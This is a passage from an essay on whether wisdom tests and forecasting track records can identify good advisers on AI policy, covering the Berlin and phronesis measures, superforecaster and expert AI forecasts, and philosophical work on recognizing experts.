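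He makes the same objection to tests of wise reasoning, including the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wonders whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck could consider everyone's point of view and conclude that Jim should go back because he is somebody's property. Maryam can easily see that her friend dislikes psychologists, but she finds it hard to judge how much that dislike should count when a child's development is at stake. The scale doesn't assess whether she judges this well.

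Swartwood accepts that a problem can have more than one good solution. He denies only that every solution people reach by wise reasoning is good. Still, he considers this research the most promising account so far of the kinds of reasoning that wisdom requires.

### Studying wisdom without measuring it

A test that doesn't need success conditions would avoid the argument. James Shanteau and colleagues designed one for fields where nobody knows the right answers. It compares how finely a judge discriminates between different cases with how consistently the judge treats similar ones. Swartwood replies that a chess player could apply subtle rules with perfect consistency and lose every game. Applying the test to wisdom is also difficult because someone first has to decide which cases are similar. In another of his examples, a man gets a relative with schizophrenia to take his medicine by telling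 him it is a painkiller. Deciding whether this resembles Maryam keeping quiet about the boy requires seeing which features of the two cases matter, which itself takes some wisdom.

Another possibility is to test people only on decisions with an obvious right answer. Swartwood says that some decisions are easy, such as whether to yell at a partner who has calmly raised a worry about money. A test of such decisions would have clear success conditions and could identify people with terrible judgment. But the test conditions would not be representative, and people mostly need advice about hard cases. Similarly, testing chess players only on positions with a checkmate in one move would separate beginners from everyone else but not good players from great ones.

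Psychologists could also say that their tests measure a different kind of wisdom from the one philosophers discuss. Swartwood would regret this, because both psychologists and the public usually assume that wisdom helps people make good decisions. He also doesn't expect better tests to solve the problem, because he agrees with the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse that no set of rules would let an unwise person work out what to do in every situation. In chess, by contrast, a short rule defines checkmate, even though the game also has a vast number of positions.

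He therefore recommends that philosophers and psychologists keep studying practical wisdom together without expecting to measure it. He points out that evolutionary theory can explain how an animal as strange as the platypus arose, although nobody could have used it to predict one. Similarly, philosophers could work out which abilities wisdom requires, and psychologists could study how people develop them, for example by finding out whether people who learn to manage their emotions and reason carefully also become better at giving advice.

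This program seems sensible, but the comparison with evolution overstates how easily its explanations can be tested. Biologists can test theirs against fossils and DNA. Researchers who can't identify wise people can still test explanations of how the prerequisites develop, but it will be much harder to test explanations of how people become wise.

### Ardelt's criticism and the agreement between tests

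In 2004, well before Swartwood's article, Ardelt published a critical review of the Berlin approach. She objected that its tests measure people's knowledge rather than whether they are wise. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) describes the underlying dispute. The Berlin group holds that wisdom can exist outside a person, in a religious text or in somebody's solution to a hypothetical dilemma, while Ardelt sees it as a fairly stable combination of a person's ways of thinking, feeling, wanting and behaving. On her view, the anthropology student might have learned some wise ideas without becoming wiser.

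Her own scale relies on what people say about themselves, and foolish people may rate themselves as very wise. To reduce this problem, it includes statements like "Ignorance is bliss", which may look harmless to someone unwise but lower the score of anyone who agrees with them. According to Dong and colleagues, scores on self-report scales still tend to correlate with measures of the desire to make a good impression.

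If the various wisdom tests picked out the same people, that would be some evidence that they measure something real. Dong and colleagues report that correlations between the tests usually fall between 0.20 and 0.40, which is low for tests of the same thing. Some disagreement might be expected, because the tests are of different kinds. Ardelt (2023) sorts them by whether they assess general knowledge or personal wisdom, whether they emphasize thinking or other qualities, and whether they use raters or questionnaires.

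Tests of the same kind hardly agree any better. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* gives a correlation of 0.27 between two tests that use raters, the Berlin test and Staudinger and Mickler's later test of personal wisdom. Two questionnaires, Ardelt's scale and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, correlate at 0.26.

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.30 and scores on both follow a bell curve. Only about 22 percent of the people in the top tenth on one test would also be in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10 percent by chance. A committee that used one test to choose its wisest candidate would therefore probably have chosen someone else if it had used the other.

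Random error in the scores lowers these correlations, but it probably doesn't explain why they are so low. Adults who retake the Berlin test get similar scores, so the correlation between sittings is much higher than the correlation with other tests. Questionnaires and rated answers may correlate weakly partly because they measure different things. Dong and colleagues suggest that a hard problem brings out a person's best thinking, while a questionnaire captures how the person usually thinks. This wouldn't explain why two questionnaires correlate weakly with each other.

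*How to measure wisdom* compares several popular tests and notes how much the theories behind them differ. Judith Glück and colleagues selected the 21 statements that best reflected what three of the questionnaires had in common. They acknowledged that the resulting scale doesn't represent any particular theory of wisdom. It may be a convenient way to find people who would do well on the longer questionnaires, but it can't show that those questionnaires measure wisdom.

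In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong and colleagues also combined the results of 44 articles and unpublished projects on wisdom and well-being. Self-report and rated tests both correlated with well-being, especially with a sense of personal growth. Most theories would lead us to expect this, as well as the link with openness, which counts in favor of the tests. But the researchers didn't examine how good anyone's decisions were, so these results don't show whether people who score well on the tests also decide well.

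### The Short Phronesis Measure

The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham is more optimistic than Swartwood. Its *New Short Phronesis Measure* says that "Phronesis can be measured" and quotes the philosopher Nancy Snow, who recommends the test to anyone who wants to measure practical wisdom accurately. It also quotes Grossmann, who praises the developers for taking a pragmatic approach to an "almost impossible task".

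McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson built the test in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (2025). They began with 189 questions, many of which ChatGPT had generated from examples that McLoughlin wrote, and gave them to about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. They kept 107 questions, which fell into ten groups, and found the same ten groups in new samples of about 1,000 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States. When 295 of the British participants took the test again two months later, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the ten groups of questions.

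The ten groups did not fit into the four larger ones the researchers had expected, which were perceiving moral issues, having the right emotions, wanting to be good and weighing conflicting values. Two years earlier, the Jubilee Centre's *Phronesis* report had found a good fit with three components and an adequate fit with four. The structure of practical wisdom seems to depend a good deal on how researchers analyze the answers.

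Some of the questions have right answers, but these test whether people notice a moral issue, not whether they decide well. One asks whether a decision would affect your character. The right answer is yes for deciding what to do about a colleague who claims credit for your work, and no for choosing your next novel. Another asks which two of four traits matter most in deciding what to do after you find a wallet full of money. You earn points for choosing "honesty" and "practicality," but not "humor" or "resilience."

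McLoughlin and colleagues also tried 22 questions about what to decide. Each gave two considerations, and people marked on a seven-point scale how they would balance them. The researchers scored the answers in three ways:

- The midpoint was correct, because it balanced one's own interests with other people's.
- The correct answer was the one whose choosers were flourishing most, on average.
- The more an answer favored other people, the better.

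This was an attempt to supply what Swartwood says is missing, and it shows how hard that is. The first rule would be wrong for someone choosing between saving a drowning child and keeping their shoes dry. The second assumes that people whose lives are going well give the best answers, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. The third would reward people who let others exploit them. None of the 22 questions appears to be among the 107 in the final test.

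To validate the test, McLoughlin and colleagues compared its scores with scores on a questionnaire about flourishing, which covers emotional and physical health, relationships, purpose, character and money. The table gives the correlations for six of the ten groups of questions.

| Group of questions | Type of answer | Emotional health (UK / US) | Character strengths (UK / US) |
|---|---|---|---|
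| Identifying the relevant virtues | Right or wrong | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Seeing that a choice affects character | Right or wrong | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Seeing that a choice does not affect character | Right or wrong | −0.03 / −0.06 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Managing emotions | Self-report | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| Deliberating carefully | Self-report | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.45 |
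| Feeling bad about acting badly | Self-report | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.30 / 0.34 |

Scores on the questions with right answers hardly correlate with flourishing. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that this is because adults already know what is morally relevant, and that knowing what is good doesn't make people do it. A less flattering explanation is that most of the correlations supporting the test are between two things people say about themselves. Someone who claims to gather all the details before judging right and wrong will probably also claim to have a good character, whether or not either claim is true.

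Answers to the right-or-wrong questions were somewhat related to character. People who answered more of them correctly scored slightly lower on psychopathy (correlations of −0.10 to −0.25). People who said they aspired to be good scored slightly higher on narcissism (0.16).

The test also predicted most aspects of flourishing two months later. For example, it accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in emotional health. But people who feel well tend to still feel well two months later. With earlier emotional health taken into account, adding the test raised the share of variation explained only from 47 to 51 percent.

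### Well-being in place of success conditions

McLoughlin and colleagues treat these results as evidence for Aristotle's claim that practical wisdom helps people flourish. If Tsai is right that wisdom is a skill that promotes well-being, then well-being might be a measure of wisdom, as winning is a measure of skill in chess. A test of wisdom would then be valid if high scorers had better lives.

But people can have good lives for other reasons, such as being healthy, being rich or having had good parents. Glück and Weststrate have proposed, with some supporting evidence, that very wise people usually have high well-being, while people with high well-being often aren't especially wise. If so, a test that only identified contented people would correlate with well-being at least as strongly as a test of wisdom would. Wise decisions can also hurt the people who make them. An engineer who reports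 a dangerous fault may lose their job and most of their friends, and a flourishing questionnaire would measure those losses but not the wisdom of the decision.

Researchers would also have to agree on what flourishing is. In a study of 230 American undergraduates, Ardelt and a coauthor found that scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale at the start of a semester predicted flourishing at the end. McLoughlin and colleagues welcome the result but deny that the study measured either practical wisdom or flourishing in Aristotle's sense.

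Agreement with other tests or with expert opinion can't replace success conditions either. Researchers could trust the best-move task because it agreed with rankings based on games. But two wisdom tests may agree because both give high scores to fluent discussion of other people's perspectives. Grossmann and colleagues checked an early test of wise reasoning by having wisdom researchers and professional counselors rank the answers, but nobody had established that these experts could recognize good decisions.

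A better check would look at what happens to the people who receive advice. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* mentions a study in which ratings of the wisdom of people's advice predicted clinical psychologists' assessments of its potential to prevent suicide. This is closer to a real result because survival is a very clear success condition. However, the comparison used the psychologists' opinions of the advice and did not count deaths.

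To match the teaching study, researchers would have to randomly assign crisis-line callers to volunteers with high or low wisdom scores, then follow up with the callers. If those who spoke to high scorers did better, the scores would measure something useful about giving advice in a crisis. That skill might still be narrow, just as getting pupils through standardized tests is only one part of teaching.

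### High scorers and the future of AI

Suppose a parliamentary committee gives its prospective advisers a new Berlin-style problem. A country could delay its most advanced AI projects for five years; what should it consider and do? Two candidates get the maximum score on all five criteria, but one recommends the delay and the other opposes it. If one recommendation is a serious mistake, the committee can't tell which from the scores, because Berlin raters don't grade the recommendation.

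The committee would still have learned that both candidates thought of many people whom the delay would affect, connected the decision with its historical setting and explained how to revise it if events took an unexpected turn. Marcus, the imagined engineer who forgot that people outside the industry might want time to prepare, would have scored badly. The test is therefore more useful for identifying advisers who overlook whole categories of things that matter than for choosing among those who don't.

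Raters who score how well a speaker deals with uncertainty don't check whether that speaker is uncertain to the right degree, so a high score is easy to misread. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, someone who puts it at 50 percent, and someone who declines to give a number could all get a 7.

The committee would learn less from the questionnaires. A high score on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale means that a candidate remembers having considered the other side in some personal conflict. Part of the score on the Short Phronesis Measure depends on how calm people think they would stay after spilling a drink on their clothes. Officials should be calm and fair-minded during a crisis over AI, but calm, fair-minded people can still adopt a terrible policy. Candidates who wanted the job would also have a reason to exaggerate, unlike most volunteers in a psychology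 study.

Low scores may be more informative than high ones. If Swartwood is right that the tests measure prerequisites of wisdom, a candidate who really lacks those prerequisites isn't wise. But a test can miss qualities that a candidate has, especially if the candidate answers briefly or modestly. The committee should ask such candidates to elaborate before rejecting them.

Short-term predictions about AI have clear success conditions. After a candidate has made a few hundred, the committee could give the candidate a score based on results, like an Elo rating.

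## What the record of AI forecasts shows about general judgment

Researchers usually score forecasts about AI with the Brier score, which meteorologists also use. Forecasts are the only part of judging whether AI goes well that anyone can score this way, so they offer a test of whether people with good general judgment forecast AI accurately even when they know little about it.

To calculate the score, take the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), square the gaps and add them up. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens scores

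(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 2, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If events a forecaster considers 75 percent likely happen 75 percent of the time, reporting 75 percent gives an average score of 0.375, while reporting 100 percent gives 0.5.

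### Open-minded thinking and accuracy in geopolitics

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a forecasting tournament among five university teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 of the winning team's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. A typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the next three months. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.30. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

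Some forecasters were consistently better than others. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years. The researchers also put the top 2 percent into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters.

Actively open-minded thinking, a trait that resembles wise reasoning, was weakly correlated with accuracy. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes it as including a willingness to consider other opinions, responding to evidence against one's own beliefs, and not rushing to a conclusion. Volunteers who scored higher on a seven-item questionnaire about it tended to make better forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.10, so open-mindedness accounted for about 1 percent of the differences in accuracy. Two related measures,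 dislike of ambiguity and whether people saw themselves as having one big theory or many small ones, were not significantly correlated with accuracy.

The true link may be stronger than this. Nearly all the volunteers described themselves as open-minded, with an average of 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the effect of a trait that varies so little is hard to detect. People may also be wrong about how open-minded they are.

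There is better evidence that open-minded practices improve accuracy than that the trait does. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, which shared news articles, argued about the evidence and criticized their own reasoning. Team members were more accurate (a correlation of 0.30), as were people trained to look for comparable past cases and to watch for wishful thinking (0.17). Swartwood hoped that people could learn which ways of deciding work well, and in this tournament they could, because every question eventually had an answer.

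Intelligence and knowledge of current affairs each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, about twice that of open-mindedness. Mellers and colleagues illustrate the value of knowledge with a question about whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favor might have expected recognition soon, unless they also knew how many ways the permanent members of the Security Council had to delay a vote. So even in geopolitics, where superforecasters first became known, good thinking habits worked better with some domain knowledge.

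### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared how superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity's survival. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. From June to October, participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages. The institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

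According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of structured debate hardly changed either figure.

Nobody can check those estimates yet, but by 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

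| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but not well. If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent has a Brier score of 1.67 and the other group's forecast of 2.3 percent has a score of 1.91, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored much better than either.

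The experts' greater knowledge of AI may not be why they did better, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

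Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. General forecasting skill therefore helped a good deal, compared with having neither that skill nor specialist knowledge.

However, individuals in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

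### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasters had much more warning by 2025, since the public had been using capable chatbots for more than two years, but most still underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what these leaders expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it.

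Many of the forecasts Todd examined come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

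A later round of the panel had the same problem. In late 2025 the median expert thought AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, a new OpenAI model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, so one lucky solution would have changed the score by almost seven points, but the median expert had still expected that score about five years too late. Experts and superforecasters expect similar progress in most of the panel's forecasts, and where they differ, the experts tend to expect more.

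Specialists also made one of the largest mistakes. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these problems, with a computer-checked proof. The panel's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

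Publishing research on machine learning evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. Todd's account of what went wrong suggests that the missing knowledge was more specific. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend it had followed since 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often chose a number halfway between. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores can grow exponentially, so that a score that has risen from 10 to 20 percent next reaches something closer to 40 percent than 30. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts after that.

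An adviser like Helen could learn the point about multiplication in a few minutes. Knowing which trend to extend was harder, and people who followed AI for a living disagreed about it.

### A group that followed AI closely

Another survey shows how well people who follow AI closely can predict its progress, and where their close attention stops helping. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted what would happen by the end of the year. Almost three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though few had much. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

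| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
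| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The newsletter readers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Most of the institute's panel, forecasting months later with more evidence, expected a lower score even though their target date was a year later. The readers overestimated some results and underestimated others, so they were not simply enthusiasts. This comparison is the best evidence in the record that familiarity with AI improves forecasts about it.

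Forecasts were less accurate for AI's effects on society than for its benchmark scores. Forecasters who were close on most benchmarks underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons, which it did. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate.

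Mistakes about social effects don't always go in the same direction. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic output by now. Someone who had learned only that forecasters underestimate AI, and so raised every prediction, would have been wrong about both.

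Forecasters can also expect too much of the technology itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd still considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

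Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public did on one question about their own specialty. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI had probably drawn level by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One question is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that superforecasters are too cautious about AI when they don't know the work it is learning to do.

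### Social scientists and simple trends

If familiarity with a subject helps people forecast it, social scientists should be good at predicting social change, which is a large part of how AI will turn out. Grossmann helped organize a test of this, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). Teams of scientists received more than three years of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and predicted each measure month by month for the year from May 2020. Six months in, teams could submit new forecasts using the latest data.

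On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. In the first round, with 86 teams, they beat all three simple rules on only one of 12 measures. In the second, with 120 teams, they did so on five, but on political polarization they were much less accurate than a straight line through past data. The year was unusual because the COVID-19 pandemic had just begun. But the researchers had chosen these measures partly because earlier work suggested that a pandemic would affect them, so theories of social change might have been especially useful that year.

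Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. General training in social science was not enough. Similarly, in the AI forecasts, a career in machine learning didn't prevent very large mistakes, but close attention to particular trends seemed to help. The value of mixed teams gives some support to people who favor breadth, though breadth across a team is different from breadth in one person.

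Only one of the best teams from the first round was among the best in the second. In the geopolitical tournament, by contrast, good forecasters stayed good over many questions. Twelve trends in one unusual year may be too few to reveal a lasting skill, and a short track record may be too little to choose a judge by for the same reason.

### How much the record counts against general judgment

Superforecasters come closest to having proven general judgment, yet they repeatedly gave lower probabilities than AI specialists did to outcomes that later occurred. This is real evidence against relying on good judgment without domain knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had access to the relevant knowledge through months of hearing the specialists' arguments, but their forecasts still fell short of the specialists'.

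But superforecasters made fewer separate mistakes than it seems. Scores on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so someone who misjudged that speed would get all of them wrong. Many of the later forecasts depend on the same thing. The record shows one very important error over several years, which is weaker evidence than many unrelated errors would be.

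These people became superforecasters because they were accurate about elections, wars and bond ratings over periods of months, not because they were wise. The measured link between that accuracy and open-mindedness was small. They resemble Irene, the imagined forecaster with excellent calibration, more than Helen. A wise person who knew little about AI might have done no better. She might also have recognized that she knew too little to judge and declined to give a number, which no scoring rule rewards.

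The forecasters' errors were mostly about how capable AI would become, so their record is evidence about who should supply the estimates. It provides very little evidence about who should weigh the aims.

Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show who is right about the long term either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI similarly found that the newsletter readers who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

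The superforecasters' error could still matter for their estimate of extinction risk. If they thought the risk was low mainly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimate. If they instead thought people would keep control of even very capable AI, faster progress should change their minds less. The next large group of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

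The Brier score is of little use for the extinction estimates. The scores can be calculated only if humanity survives until 2100, and in that case a forecast of 3 percent will score 0.0018 and one of 0.38 percent will score about 0.00003. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecaster thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the second did.

People who have to decide about AI also need conditional forecasts, which are difficult to score even in the short term. These are forecasts of what will follow if something happens, whereas traditional forecasts are about whether it will happen (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. In the latest contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of ten bots, but the margin was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026,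 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A parliamentary committee may soon be able to get Irene's probabilities cheaply from software. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test in these systems.

Evidence from human forecasters is somewhat encouraging. The geopolitical tournament included conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if the United Nations added names to a sanctions list, and whether it would if the United Nations did not. Mellers and colleagues found that people who were good at other types of question tended to be good at these too. But only one of the two conditions can come true, so researchers can score only half of each answer. A committee considering a delay to AI projects needs to know the chance of disaster with the delay and without it, but it will never find out how good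 the forecast was for the option it rejected.

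## How a wise judge of AI futures could be recognized

A parliamentary committee that wants advice on AI has to choose its advisers before it can see which of them turn out to be right. Its members may know little about AI and be no wiser than the candidates. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The questioner would have to ask about health and disease and judge whether the answers were correct. Only a doctor could do that, so it seems that only a doctor can recognize a doctor.

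This conclusion is too pessimistic for medicine, because people who know nothing about disease can still notice that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. It is more plausible for advice about how to live or what to do about AI, where people have no similar outcome to count.

### Modern versions of the problem

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, and who can't become an expert before deciding. Some philosophers hold that people may believe whatever others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That is no help here, because the layperson can't believe both experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

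- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who are able to assess experts think of them, including any degrees and licenses
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records, meaning their results on questions whose answers have since become known

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople have little chance of settling a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts' reliability will give them a better justified opinion.

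Goldman was writing mainly about factual questions. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that the problem has no solution for moral advice, because nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one. He called this the credentials problem. By a moral expert he meant someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. In his view, people who aren't moral experts can't tell whether the advice is correct, even after hearing the reasons for it, because it takes moral expertise to tell good moral reasons from bad ones. Moral experts could tell, but they don't need the advice.

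Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* extends the problem of recognizing experts beyond morality. In some fields anyone can check an expert's results, such as whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Outsiders can check other fields indirectly. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field with neither kind of check a cognitive island, where only people who are already competent can recognize competence. He considers morality and art the most likely examples.

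Judging whether AI will go well is only partly like this. Anyone can check whether a model did what a forecaster predicted it would do by December. Longer forecasts resemble a "cognitive swamp", Nguyen's term for a field, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, that outsiders could check in principle but not in practice for a long time. Weighing safety against liberty is closer to a true island, because no later event will show that someone weighed them correctly.

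### Choosing an adviser with imperfect judgment

Nguyen thinks Cholbi's argument goes wrong by dividing people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Most people are somewhere in between. In one of Nguyen's examples, a teacher has to decide immediately whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher's friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same moral conclusions as the teacher, but much faster, so it is sensible to follow her advice. In another example, someone with generally good moral judgment knows they tend to miss racial insensitivity. They ask Jed, whose judgment has seemed sound on matters they both understand, about an idea for a Halloween costume, and give it up on his advice without seeing what is wrong with it.

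People can even recognize advisers who are better judges than they are. If an adviser keeps raising arguments you hadn't thought of, and you usually change your mind after thinking them over, you have reason to rate the adviser's judgment above your own.

A later chapter by Cholbi (2018), *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, suggests a reply. A good lawyer whose self-interest clouds her judgment of her own case should hire another lawyer, but Cholbi says she is then in effect a non-expert consulting an expert. He could describe Jed's friend in the same way. That would preserve the claim that experts don't need other experts, but also make the credentials problem easier to solve, because a "non-expert" of this kind can use sound judgment about other matters to choose an adviser. Cholbi also thinks basic moral knowledge is widespread, so few people have to choose an adviser without any.

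However, people with bad judgment will tend to choose bad advisers. A racist looking for moral guidance will probably get it from a more extreme racist and become worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and says it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. They check their opinions with others, as they should, but they use the same faulty judgment to decide whom to ask. Similarly, a committee member who cares only about economic growth may be most impressed by candidates who point out benefits of growth that the member had missed.

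The committee also has to justify its choice to the public. Following the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Nguyen argues that as long as people disagree deeply about morality, there can't be a "public license" for moral experts, meaning a way of rating them that everyone accepts. Nobody has a test of moral vision comparable to an optician's eyesight test. So the committee might find a wise adviser and still be unable to show citizens with different values that the adviser is wise.

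### Credentials and reputation

A credential shows that the people who awarded it think the holder has mastered their methods and accepts what they consider the basic facts. Its value depends on whether outsiders can tell that the field succeeds. Nguyen trusts licensed aeronautical engineers because planes rarely fall out of the sky. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how to build AI systems, since the systems work. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast AI's progress, because researchers with doctorates in the field have made some of the largest mistakes about it.

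No field has visible successes of this kind at deciding what to do, all things considered. Moral philosophy is the obvious candidate. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, 2024) reports that almost half of those surveyed thought philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases. The philosophers may be right, but they were rating their own profession, and they disagreed about what its expertise consists of. Bina and colleagues note that qualifications, reputation, consensus and track record all work badly as signs of moral expertise, because people first have to agree on how to measure a moral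 expert's reliability.

Using a real credential outside its field is easier than forging one, so few people need to forge one. Marcus, the imagined engineer, would do this if he let the committee assume that his knowledge of training runs qualified him to weigh the interests of hospital patients. A group with strong views could also found an institute and award fellowships to people who share those views.

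A reputation for wisdom is some evidence of wisdom, since public figures whom a panel nominated as wise did well on the Berlin tests. But reputations can spread like rumors, and Goldman points out that a rumor doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it without checking it. Candidates can also build a reputation through publicity.

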